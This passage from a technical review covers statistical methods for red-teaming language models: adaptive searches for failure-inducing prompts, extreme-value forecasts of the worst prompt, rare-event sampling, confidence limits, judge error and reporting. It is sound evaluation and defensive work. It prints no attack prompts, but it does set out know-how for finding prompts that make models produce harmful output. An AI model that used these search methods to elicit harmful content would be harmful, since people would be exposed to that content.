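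Their main method was a form of Thompson sampling. It samples a failure probability for each scenario from a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution, where s and f are the scenario's failures and passes so far. The distribution is flat at first and narrows as results come in. The method multiplies each sampled probability by the scenario's impact score and runs the scenario with the highest product. The contextual version also predicts each scenario's failure rate from features such as whether a payment is involved, and gives that prediction the weight of two extra runs.

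With a budget of 50 runs, the contextual version reached 86% of the highest possible score. The other three adaptive methods reached 66–82%, while uniform choice reached 25% and random choice 24%.

About half of this advantage came from the impact scores, which were known in advance. The study's cost figures imply that the contextual method found about 44 failures in its 50 runs, while uniform choice found about 22. The failures found by the contextual method also had 1.7 times the average impact (4.9 compared with 2.9).

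About 42% of all runs failed, so these failures were not rare. The score also gave full credit for repeated failures of the same scenario, which suits a tester who wants many total failures more than one who wants distinct problems. If every scenario failed once in 1,000 runs, 50 runs would contain no failure 95% of the time and would provide almost no evidence about which scenarios to repeat. The search would still favour high-impact scenarios, which is a sensible way to spend a small budget even when nothing fails.

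### Forecasting the worst prompt from a random sample

A tester can also try to predict how bad the worst prompt in a large set will be without finding it. Jones and colleagues do this by measuring the failure probability of each prompt in a small random sample and extrapolating from the highest values. The method doesn't need a measure of distance between prompts, but it assumes that the highest failure probabilities rise in a regular way as the sample grows.

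The argument comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, settles down to a fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family. They first convert each failure probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β, S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β)). When ψ is large, this is almost exactly e^(−(ψ − μ)/β), so its logarithm is a straight line:

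ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the score Q(n) that one prompt in n exceeds, set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecast for the worst failure probability p among n prompts is then exp(−e^(−Q(n))), so −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.00001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 11.5 and 6.9, so the second is 0.6 times the first. Multiplying −ln p by 0.6 for each further tenfold drop in the fraction of prompts gives the remaining rows.

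| Number of prompts | −ln p | Worst failure probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.51 | 0.00001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.14 | 0.016 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.49 | 0.083 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.49 | 0.22 | Forecast |

None of the first thousand prompts would look dangerous in an ordinary test, but a million prompts are forecast to include one that makes the model fail more than a fifth of the time.

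Measuring a failure probability of 0.00001 by sampling takes hundreds of thousands of responses. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by computing the model's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other harmful wording and requires access to the model's token probabilities.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% missed by more than three orders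 of magnitude on average.

A smaller experiment used repeated sampling and counted any response that contained a key piece of harmful information. With at least 100 responses per prompt, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst failure probability would exceed 0.5.

The forecasts can also help to choose which model writes the prompts. Jones and colleagues compared one model with another that could write 10 to 100 times as many prompts for the same compute. Following the forecasts gave the better option 63% of the time, against 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

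### Where the forecast breaks

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the forecast's error into parts. One is sampling noise, which tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. Another comes from the shape of the tail. If the true relationship is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low.

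The most dangerous error occurs when the large set contains a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacks. The line then describes only the other prompts, and the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a response began with an offensive word, using real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst of 2,050 others. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its failures become easier to forecast, which requires the ability to train it.

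This makes forecasting less useful when only a few prompts can trigger a failure. In the pool where 20 of 10,000 prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, a random sample of 100 misses all 20 with probability 82%. The ten highest failure probabilities in the sample are then all zero, and there is no line to fit. Forecasting suits pools where many prompts have small but different failure probabilities, so that the highest measured ones give some indication of how high the unmeasured ones go.

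Small samples can also misrepresent the tail. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, measured the toxicity of model outputs and estimated a parameter that describes the tail's shape. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change this parameter by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but by only 0.009 with 30,000. The smaller sample had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test.

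Zhou's larger samples give some support to the Gumbel assumption, under which the shape parameter is 0. After a transformation that removed the upper limit on toxicity scores, the estimates for four models were between 0 and −0.18. Two were clearly negative, so those models' tails are shorter than a Gumbel tail and a straight-line forecast would be too high. However, these estimates come from scores of single outputs rather than failure probabilities of prompts.

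### Moving towards the tail in steps

If the judge gives graded scores, a tester can estimate the probability of a severe failure in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called RareTrap. It starts with random prompts, keeps the fraction with the most severe responses, and changes those prompts slightly to produce a new set whose responses are at least as severe. It repeats this until enough prompts pass the target level.

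Suppose each set has 100 prompts and the search keeps the worst 10. If 20 prompts in the third set pass the target level, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002. The search uses at most 300 queries. At that failure rate, 300 random prompts would produce 0.6 failures on average.

RareTrap needs only the target model's responses. Eshra and colleagues used it on ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly to estimate how often a prompt triggers an extremely long response. They report needing as few as 200 queries. RareTrap's prompts are strings of tokens generated from random points in a mathematical space, so its probabilities can be used to compare models but not to predict how often real users will see the behavior.

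This method again assumes a form of smoothness. If small changes to a severe prompt usually made it harmless, the search would reject most new prompts, keep repeating the old ones, and give an unreliable estimate.

### Estimating rare responses to a known prompt

Sometimes the tester already has the prompt and needs to know how often the model fails on it. Smoothness over prompts is then irrelevant, and directly measuring a failure probability of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of responses.

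Importance sampling gets round this by drawing responses from a different model, which fails more often, and correcting for the difference. If the target would produce response y with probability P(y) and the other model with probability Q(y), the estimate from k responses is

(1/k) × Σ [P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)] × (1 if yᵢ is a failure, otherwise 0)

Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 responses and the other model fails 20% of the time. In the ideal case, each kind of failure is 2,000 times as likely under the other model, so every failure gets a weight of 1/2,000. If 500 responses from the other model include about 100 failures, the estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 0.0001. By comparison, 500 responses from the target would contain no failures 95% of the time. In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can account for most of the estimate, so the other model should resemble the target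 as closely as possible.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model from the target itself. They compare the target's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to its activations as it writes. To keep the importance weights stable, they blend the altered model's token probabilities with the target's, or switch back to the target after the first few tokens. On their benchmarks, this method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

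The method needs the model's weights, but it lets the tester compare prompts that would otherwise all appear safe. For one harmful request, Phi-4's estimated failure probability was about one in a million, but the worst of 25 ordinary rewrites had a failure probability of 19%.

### Weighted ensemble sampling

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the target but change how many responses they continue. The method starts many responses at once with equal weights and pauses them at checkpoints. It groups the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, then continues the same number from each group, copying responses in small, promising groups and dropping some from large, ordinary ones. It adjusts the weights of the remaining responses so that each group's total weight stays the same.

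Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses look promising, so their group has a total weight of 0.01. After the reallocation, the group has 500 members, each with a weight of 0.00002. If a tenth of them end in failure and no other responses do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.001. Plain sampling would give the same rate on average, but from only one expected failure. The estimate is right on average however the groups are chosen, but copies of one partial response tend to end alike, so a poor grouping makes the estimate very noisy.

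Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 responses. They used 14,336 responses per run and first grouped partial responses by the model's internal activations, then by the judge's score. Their best version was as precise as plain sampling with 2.2 times as many responses. Grouping by the judge's score alone was 0.4 times as efficient as plain sampling, and random grouping was 0.2 times as efficient.

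Importance sampling did poorly on this task. The spread of its estimates implies an efficiency of about 0.6, compared with the 10 to 20 that Angell and colleagues found on their own benchmarks. The gain from either method therefore depends heavily on the model and the kind of failure. Liu and colleagues also report how far each method's average was from the true rate, but they estimated that rate from only about 13 failures, too few to rank methods whose errors differ by a few percent.

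On three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 responses per run, weighted ensemble sampling gave more precise estimates than plain sampling only for the rarest failure. When the true rate was 0.25%, its estimates varied by 27% of the true rate, while plain sampling estimates would vary by 62%. When the true rates were 2.6% and 3.8%, its estimates varied by about 20%, while plain sampling estimates would vary by 16–19%.

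Weighted ensemble sampling has another advantage if the definition of failure may change. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the judge's threshold and reused the old responses, the best version of weighted ensemble sampling gave an estimate within about 1% of the reference rate. The estimate from importance sampling was 58% too low, because it had concentrated on responses that met the original definition.

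### Keeping the worst case in every category

Quality-diversity search looks for the worst prompt in each of many categories instead of the worst overall. *Red-Bandit* describes Rainbow Teaming as using MAP-Elites to keep the highest-scoring prompt in each cell of a grid of attack styles and risk categories. MAP-Elites is also the search behind the *Manifold of Failure* maps.

The method assumes that rewriting a harmful prompt often produces another harmful one, possibly in a different cell. It therefore depends on how the rewriting model's edits affect failure rather than on embedding distance. It suits testers who want broad coverage, and failures that are rare in the prompt space but spread over many topics or styles. A grid of ten styles and ten risks has 100 cells, so 10,000 queries allow 100 attempts per cell.

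Like those maps, the finished grid doesn't show how common failures are. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming searches in general, including Rainbow Teaming.

With binary labels, the first prompt that triggers a failure in a cell scores 1, and no later prompt can beat it, even if the first triggers a failure 5% of the time and the later one always does. To avoid this, the tester needs graded scores, or several responses for each prompt that competes for a cell.

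### Choosing a method

The table matches methods to the kind of rarity, the pilot study's findings, the tester's access to the model, and the goal. "Responses" means the tester can only send prompts and read the answers.

| Rarity | Measured smoothness | Access | Goal | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In space | Neighbours of failing prompts often fail | Responses | Distinct failures | Nearest neighbours or another surrogate |
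| In space | Gentle slopes around a confirmed failure with a high failure rate | Responses | Worst prompt nearby | Zooming or HOO |
| In space | None found | Responses | Distinct failures | New random prompts, starting with those that made other models fail |
| In space, with large differences between styles or tasks | Not needed | Responses | Total or high-impact failures | Past success rates, then Thompson sampling |
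| In space, over many categories | Rewrites of failing prompts often fail | Responses with graded scores | Worst case in each category | Quality-diversity search |
| Either | Severity changes gradually as prompts change | Responses with graded scores | Failure rate over a defined set of prompts | RareTrap |
| Per draw, varying between prompts | Not needed | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt | Worst prompt in a much larger set | Tail forecast |
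| Per draw | Not needed | Responses | Failure probability of one prompt | Plain repeated sampling |
| Per draw | Not needed | Weights | Failure probability of one prompt | Importance sampling or weighted ensemble |

As an example, suppose a tester has 10,000 queries and wants to find as many distinct failing prompts as possible in a pool of 100,000, but can see only the model's responses. Unknown to the tester, 200 of the prompts fail half the time and the others never fail, so on average one random query in 1,000 produces a failure.

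The tester first sends 3,000 random prompts once each. This produces three failures on average, and at least one 95% of the time. If there are three, retesting each 20 times uses 60 queries. The tester then sends the 20 nearest neighbours of each failing prompt five times each, which uses another 300. Those 300 queries will probably produce no failures if failures are scattered, but about 37 if a quarter of the neighbours fail half the time. This small check is therefore enough to choose between the first and third rows of the table.

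That leaves 6,640 queries. If the failures are scattered, new random prompts will find about seven more. If they cluster, the tester can keep 20% of the queries random and use a nearest-neighbour ranking to choose the rest. Even a lift of 2.5, as for Qwen on AIRBench, would raise the expected number from about seven to about 15. A bandit over ten attack styles would have little data to use, because three failures are too few to show which style is worst. But if the tester has success rates from earlier tests of a similar model, they can use those to choose which prompts to send first.

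If the first 3,000 queries produce no failures, the tester should keep sending new prompts. A prompt that has given one safe response is, if anything, less likely to fail than an untested one, so repeating it is no better than trying a new one, even if prompts that can fail do so only rarely.

A tail forecast would be a poor use of this budget. With 100 responses per prompt, 10,000 queries cover only 100 prompts, and there is an 82% chance that they include none of the 200 failing prompts.

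Importance sampling is a better choice for a developer who has the model's weights and wants to know how often it complies with 20 particularly dangerous requests. With 500 responses per request, it uses 10,000 queries and can measure failure probabilities of about one in 10,000, if it works as well as it did for Angell and colleagues. The developer would also need some extra responses to tune the unsafe model, and should check a few of the more common failures against plain sampling before relying on the smallest estimates.

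## Stopping the search and reporting what it shows

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random, samples one response to each, and sees no failures. If the average failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the average failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of queries, which statisticians call the rule of three. The calculation doesn't use distances between prompts, so it holds wherever the failures are among the prompts.

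### What a clean result covers

The limit applies only to the average failure rate over the prompts the tester sampled from, so it can be correct even when some prompts always fail. If ten prompts in a pool of 100,000 failed every time, the average failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 random queries would miss all ten more than a third of the time.

Users may also send different prompts from those in the pool. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate after release without some assumption linking the test prompts to real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the user queries.

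Clean results also do little to help distinguish between very low failure rates. By Kaur's method, 10,000 clean responses are about 150 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, but only 1.6 times as likely at 0.005% as at 0.01%.

Repeated responses to one prompt don't count as separate random prompts. If the tester had sampled 1,000 prompts ten times each, and failing prompts always failed, the repeats would add no information and the limit would be 0.3% instead of 0.03%. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which counted four failing prompts out of 328. The researchers had sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of failing responses, so a reader can't calculate the failure rate per response.

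### Why an adaptive search's failure rate is biased

An adaptive search sends most of its queries where it expects failures, so its raw failure rate is usually far above the pool's average. The rule of three doesn't apply if the search finds no failures, because 10,000 safe responses from a zooming search might come from only about 20 prompts, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

Kaur treats an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, because each query depends on the earlier results. To interpret a clean campaign, the tester needs to know how often the same search succeeds on a model known to have the problem. Suppose the tester reports a failure in 90% of campaigns on such a model and in 10% of campaigns on an acceptable one. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely with the acceptable model as with the flawed one. If the rate for the acceptable model were 85%, a clean campaign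 would be only 1.5 times as likely.

The average failure rate recorded for a single prompt can instead be biased downward. Suppose a prompt fails half the time, and the search tries it once, then tries it again only if the first response was a failure. The recorded average is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is 0.375, below the true rate of 0.5. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that further samples correct an early average that is too high, but one that is too low stays in the record because the algorithm switches to other options.

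### Correcting the rate with sampling probabilities

The tester can recover the pool's average if the search chooses prompts at random with known probabilities. This is importance sampling again, applied to prompts instead of responses, so each result gets a weight that is inversely proportional to its prompt's chance of selection:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ yₜ / (N × qₜ)

Here n is the number of queries, N is the size of the pool, yₜ is 1 if query t produced a failure and 0 otherwise, and qₜ is the search's probability of choosing that prompt.

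For example, suppose a surrogate marks 1,000 of 10,000 prompts as promising. The search sends 80% of its queries to random promising prompts and 20% to random prompts from the whole pool. A promising prompt has a probability of 0.8/1,000 + 0.2/10,000 = 0.00082 on each query, and any other prompt has a probability of 0.00002. After 1,000 queries, the log might look like this:

| Group | Prompts | Queries | Failures | Weight per failure |
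|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 1,000 | 820 | 41 | 0.122 |
| Other | 9,000 | 180 | 1 | 5 |

The raw failure rate is 42/1,000, or 4.2%. The corrected rate is (41 × 0.122 + 1 × 5)/1,000, or 1.0%. The single failure in the second group accounts for half of this estimate, which would be 0.5% without that failure and 1.5% with one more in that group.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports the same problem with real models. When the sampling covered the target's failures poorly, weighted estimates were usually far too low, but they were far too high if one rare failure appeared in the sample.

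The 20% random share is essential because no weight can account for a prompt that had no chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard at Pinterest. The system there favours content with a high risk score but gives every item some chance of selection, then reweights the results. It also reports an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each sampled item. In the example above, the effective sample size is about 220 for a search of 1,000 queries.

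Zooming, UCB and ENS always pick the option with the highest score, so they provide no useful probabilities for this correction. A tester using one of them can estimate the pool's average from the random reserve alone.

### Active testing

A tester who mainly wants the average can choose the sampling probabilities for that purpose. This is called active testing. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a surrogate model to predict where the target's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, will be high. They test those items more often and correct for it with the weight

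vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

where M is the total number of items tested and qₘ is the probability of the item chosen at step m. This formula allows for the fact that the method never tests an item twice. If every remaining item is equally likely, the weight is 1. With the probabilities from the example and M = 1,000, the first query would have a weight of 0.21 for a promising prompt and 4.6 for any other.

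Berrada and colleagues reduced the computation needed by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. They used versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters as both targets and surrogates, on four text-classification tasks with up to 400 labels. The median reduction in error compared with random sampling was 32%. The small model worked as a surrogate for the large one. A variant that chose items without target predictions also worked well, which matters for red-teaming because calls to the target use up the budget.

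The clearest failure was on a set of film reviews, where active testing with the large surrogate did poorly because it kept selecting mislabelled items. Of the 45 items with the highest loss, 75% had wrong labels, and removing high-loss items fixed the problem. A judge's false alarms could mislead a red-teaming search in the same way. Active testing also gave little or no benefit on a harder set of questions when the surrogate was too weak.

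None of these tasks involved rare failures. In the example with 1,000 promising prompts, random sampling gives a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The best possible sampling probabilities would reduce it only to 0.28, and the search's own probabilities would raise it to 0.50 because they send too few queries to the group that contains half of the failures. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, likewise found that uniform sampling sometimes did better than adaptive rules.

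The gains can be much larger when the sampler identifies nearly all the failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that maths errors were concentrated on a few names and numbers, and sampled those more often. In one template, a single number accounted for 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures, and this sampling cut the queries needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156. In another template, where failures were more scattered, it saved almost nothing. Like the other adaptive searches, this method doesn't find the first failure any sooner.

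### Proving that no prompt fails often

A claim about the worst prompt needs different evidence. Suppose a tester wants to prove that no prompt fails more than 10% of the time, and knows that L = 1. As before, the embeddings fill a unit cube, and the distance between two prompts is their largest difference in any one coordinate.

The tester can divide the cube into small cubes with sides of 0.1, so that every prompt is within 0.05 of a centre. If every centre fails less than 5% of the time, every prompt must fail less than 10% of the time. In two dimensions there are 100 centres. To have 95% confidence in all 100 limits at once, the tester can allow each an error probability of 0.05/100, or 0.0005. Each centre then needs 149 tries without a failure, because 0.95^149 is just below 0.0005. The total is 14,900 queries. In ten dimensions there are 10 billion centres, each needing 508 tries without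 a failure, for a total of about 5 trillion queries.

The tester can save some queries by making a single claim about the whole cube, and only if no centre produces a failure. For the claim to be wrong, at least one centre would have to fail more than 5% of the time and still give only safe responses in testing. With 59 tries per centre, the chance of this is below 5% however many centres there are. Wider spacing also saves queries, because it reduces the number of centres by more than it increases the tries at each.

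| Test | Two dimensions | Ten dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| A limit for every centre, 10 centres per side | 14,900 | 5 trillion |
| One claim about the cube, 10 centres per side | 5,900 | 590 billion |
| One claim, best spacing (8 or 6 centres per side) | 5,056 | 11 billion |

Ignoring smoothness may be easier for a finite pool of prompts. If each of 10,000 prompts gives 29 safe responses in a row, the tester can make the same claim after 290,000 queries without assuming anything about L. In five dimensions, the grid with the best spacing needs 1.4 million queries.

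Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, study this cost for noise-free functions with a known L. Their algorithms must return the best point found and a certificate, which is a guaranteed limit on how far that point falls short of the maximum. To certify a shortfall of at most ε for a function f, the number of evaluations needed is roughly proportional to

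∫ dx / (f(x*) − f(x) + ε)^d

Here x* is the best point. If the function is flat, f(x*) − f(x) is zero everywhere and the integral is 1/ε^d, or 100 for ε = 0.1 in two dimensions. For a cone-shaped peak in the middle of the square that falls by about one unit per unit of distance, the integral is about 8. Low areas are easy to rule out, but a flat function could have an undetected bump anywhere, as in the hidden-region example. Bachoc and colleagues prove that even an algorithm designed for one particular function can't do much better than this, because its certificate must also be valid for other functions that match the results so far.

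Any single evaluation of a flat function finds its maximum, but certifying that maximum takes about (L/ε)^d evaluations. A model that never fails has a flat failure function, so the safest models are among those that need the most evaluations to certify.

### Looking at the results before the end

Testers naturally check results as they arrive, which can invalidate their confidence limits. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 responses. A tester who fixes the sample at 2,995 random queries has a 5% chance of seeing no failures and wrongly claiming that the rate is below 0.1%. If the tester instead restarts the count after every failure and makes the claim as soon as 2,995 responses in a row are safe, the chance of a wrong claim within 10,000 queries rises to 37%.

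A tester can safely check a clean run as it grows if they give up the claim at the first failure. A confidence sequence is more flexible. It is a series of limits that are all valid at once, so the tester can stop at any time. Hsu and Shekhar build their confidence sequence by keeping a running score of the evidence against each possible failure rate.

A simple version tests a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.01%. The score starts at 1. Each safe response multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, and each failure multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. If the true rate is 0.1% or higher, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore claim a rate below 0.1% as soon as the score reaches 20. This takes 3,327 safe responses if there are no failures, 5,884 if there is one and 8,441 if there are two. The first figure is 11% more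 than the fixed test requires, but one failure no longer ends the test.

Stopping rules designed to save queries can miss rare failures. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough. It removed 57–97% of the planned trials in nine validation settings. To avoid missing rare successes, the tool treats the range as five times as wide when the estimated rate is below 1%, so with the default target width of 5 percentage points, the range has to narrow to 1 point. By the zero-failure formula, that takes roughly 300 clean responses, far too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The tool also assumes that prompts arrive in random order, which isn't true of an adaptive search.

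### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these limits assume that the judge is right. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight automatic judges with human labels on 1,040 responses to an automated attack. People had labelled 48 of the responses as harmful. The classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed 21 of those 48 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 992. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 but wrongly flagged 20.

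With these error rates, most flags would be false when failures are rare. If the same rates held for a model that fails once in 1,000 responses, the HarmBench classifier would catch about 6 of the 10 real failures in 10,000 responses and raise about 60 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 would catch 9 and raise about 200. Dobi and colleagues note that even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of all flags false at this failure rate.

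If the error rates are known, a standard correction is

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's measured error rates. Measuring the HarmBench classifier's false-alarm rate on only 992 safe responses would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.44 percentage points, more than four times the failure rate itself.

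A person could instead read all 66 flagged responses to remove the false alarms, but this wouldn't find the failures the judge missed. If about 6 flags are real and the judge flags 56% of failures, the estimate is again about 10 failures in 10,000. That percentage has to be measured on a separate set of known failures. Checking a few hundred unflagged responses wouldn't help much, because finding no failures in 300 would show only that fewer than about 1% of unflagged responses are failures.

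A clean result is also weaker evidence when the judge misses failures. If a judge catches a share s of failures and flags nothing in 10,000 random responses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.0003/s. For a judge that catches one failure in five, that is 0.15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which describes judges with about this catch rate on customer-transaction agents, warns that without human labels, a flagged rate of zero puts no upper limit on the true rate.

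### Retesting the failures

The prompts with the worst records at the end of a search look bad partly because of sampling error. Suppose 100 prompts each fail 5% of the time, and the tester samples 20 responses to each. There is an 80% chance that at least one prompt will fail four or more times, giving it an observed failure rate of at least 20%. The tester should therefore estimate the worst prompts' failure rates using only new responses.

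Scoring new responses with the same judge doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes consistently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with 6,442 human-checked labels and found that the judges overestimated how often attacks succeeded. It also warns that an attack can appear to improve only because it exploits the judge's false alarms. A person, or at least a different judge, should therefore check the new responses.

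### What to report

Many published results leave out the numbers needed to interpret them. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the report doesn't explain how it rounds.

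A search also needs a random baseline with the same budget, pool, judge and retests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike measurements. For example, a prompt that triggers a failure on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of triggering at least one in ten attempts, so a search with ten attempts per prompt would look much better than a baseline with one.

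The checklist below is a suggestion, filled in with invented results.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target and pool | Model version and temperature; 100,000 prompts about one kind of harm |
| Encoder | Name and version; reduced to 10 dimensions; straight-line distance |
| Lipschitz constant | Assumed: 1, 4 and 16. Steepest slope confirmed by retesting: 9 |
| Budget and stopping rule | 10,000 responses, fixed in advance |
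| Random share | 2,000 queries with 2 confirmed failures; average rate 0.1% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.36%) |
| Repeats | 20 new responses to each of 50 flagged prompts |
| Distinct failures | 34 prompts that failed again, in 7 groups of similar prompts |
| Worst prompt | 85 failures in 100 further responses (95% interval 76% to 91%) |
| Judge | Catches 45 of 48 known failures; a person checked every flag |
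| Random baseline | 8 distinct failures from 10,000 responses, including retests |

In this example, the slope of 9 rules out L = 1 and L = 4, so the report shouldn't use either value to claim that untested prompts are safe. The search found about four times as many distinct failures as the baseline, and that comparison doesn't depend on L.
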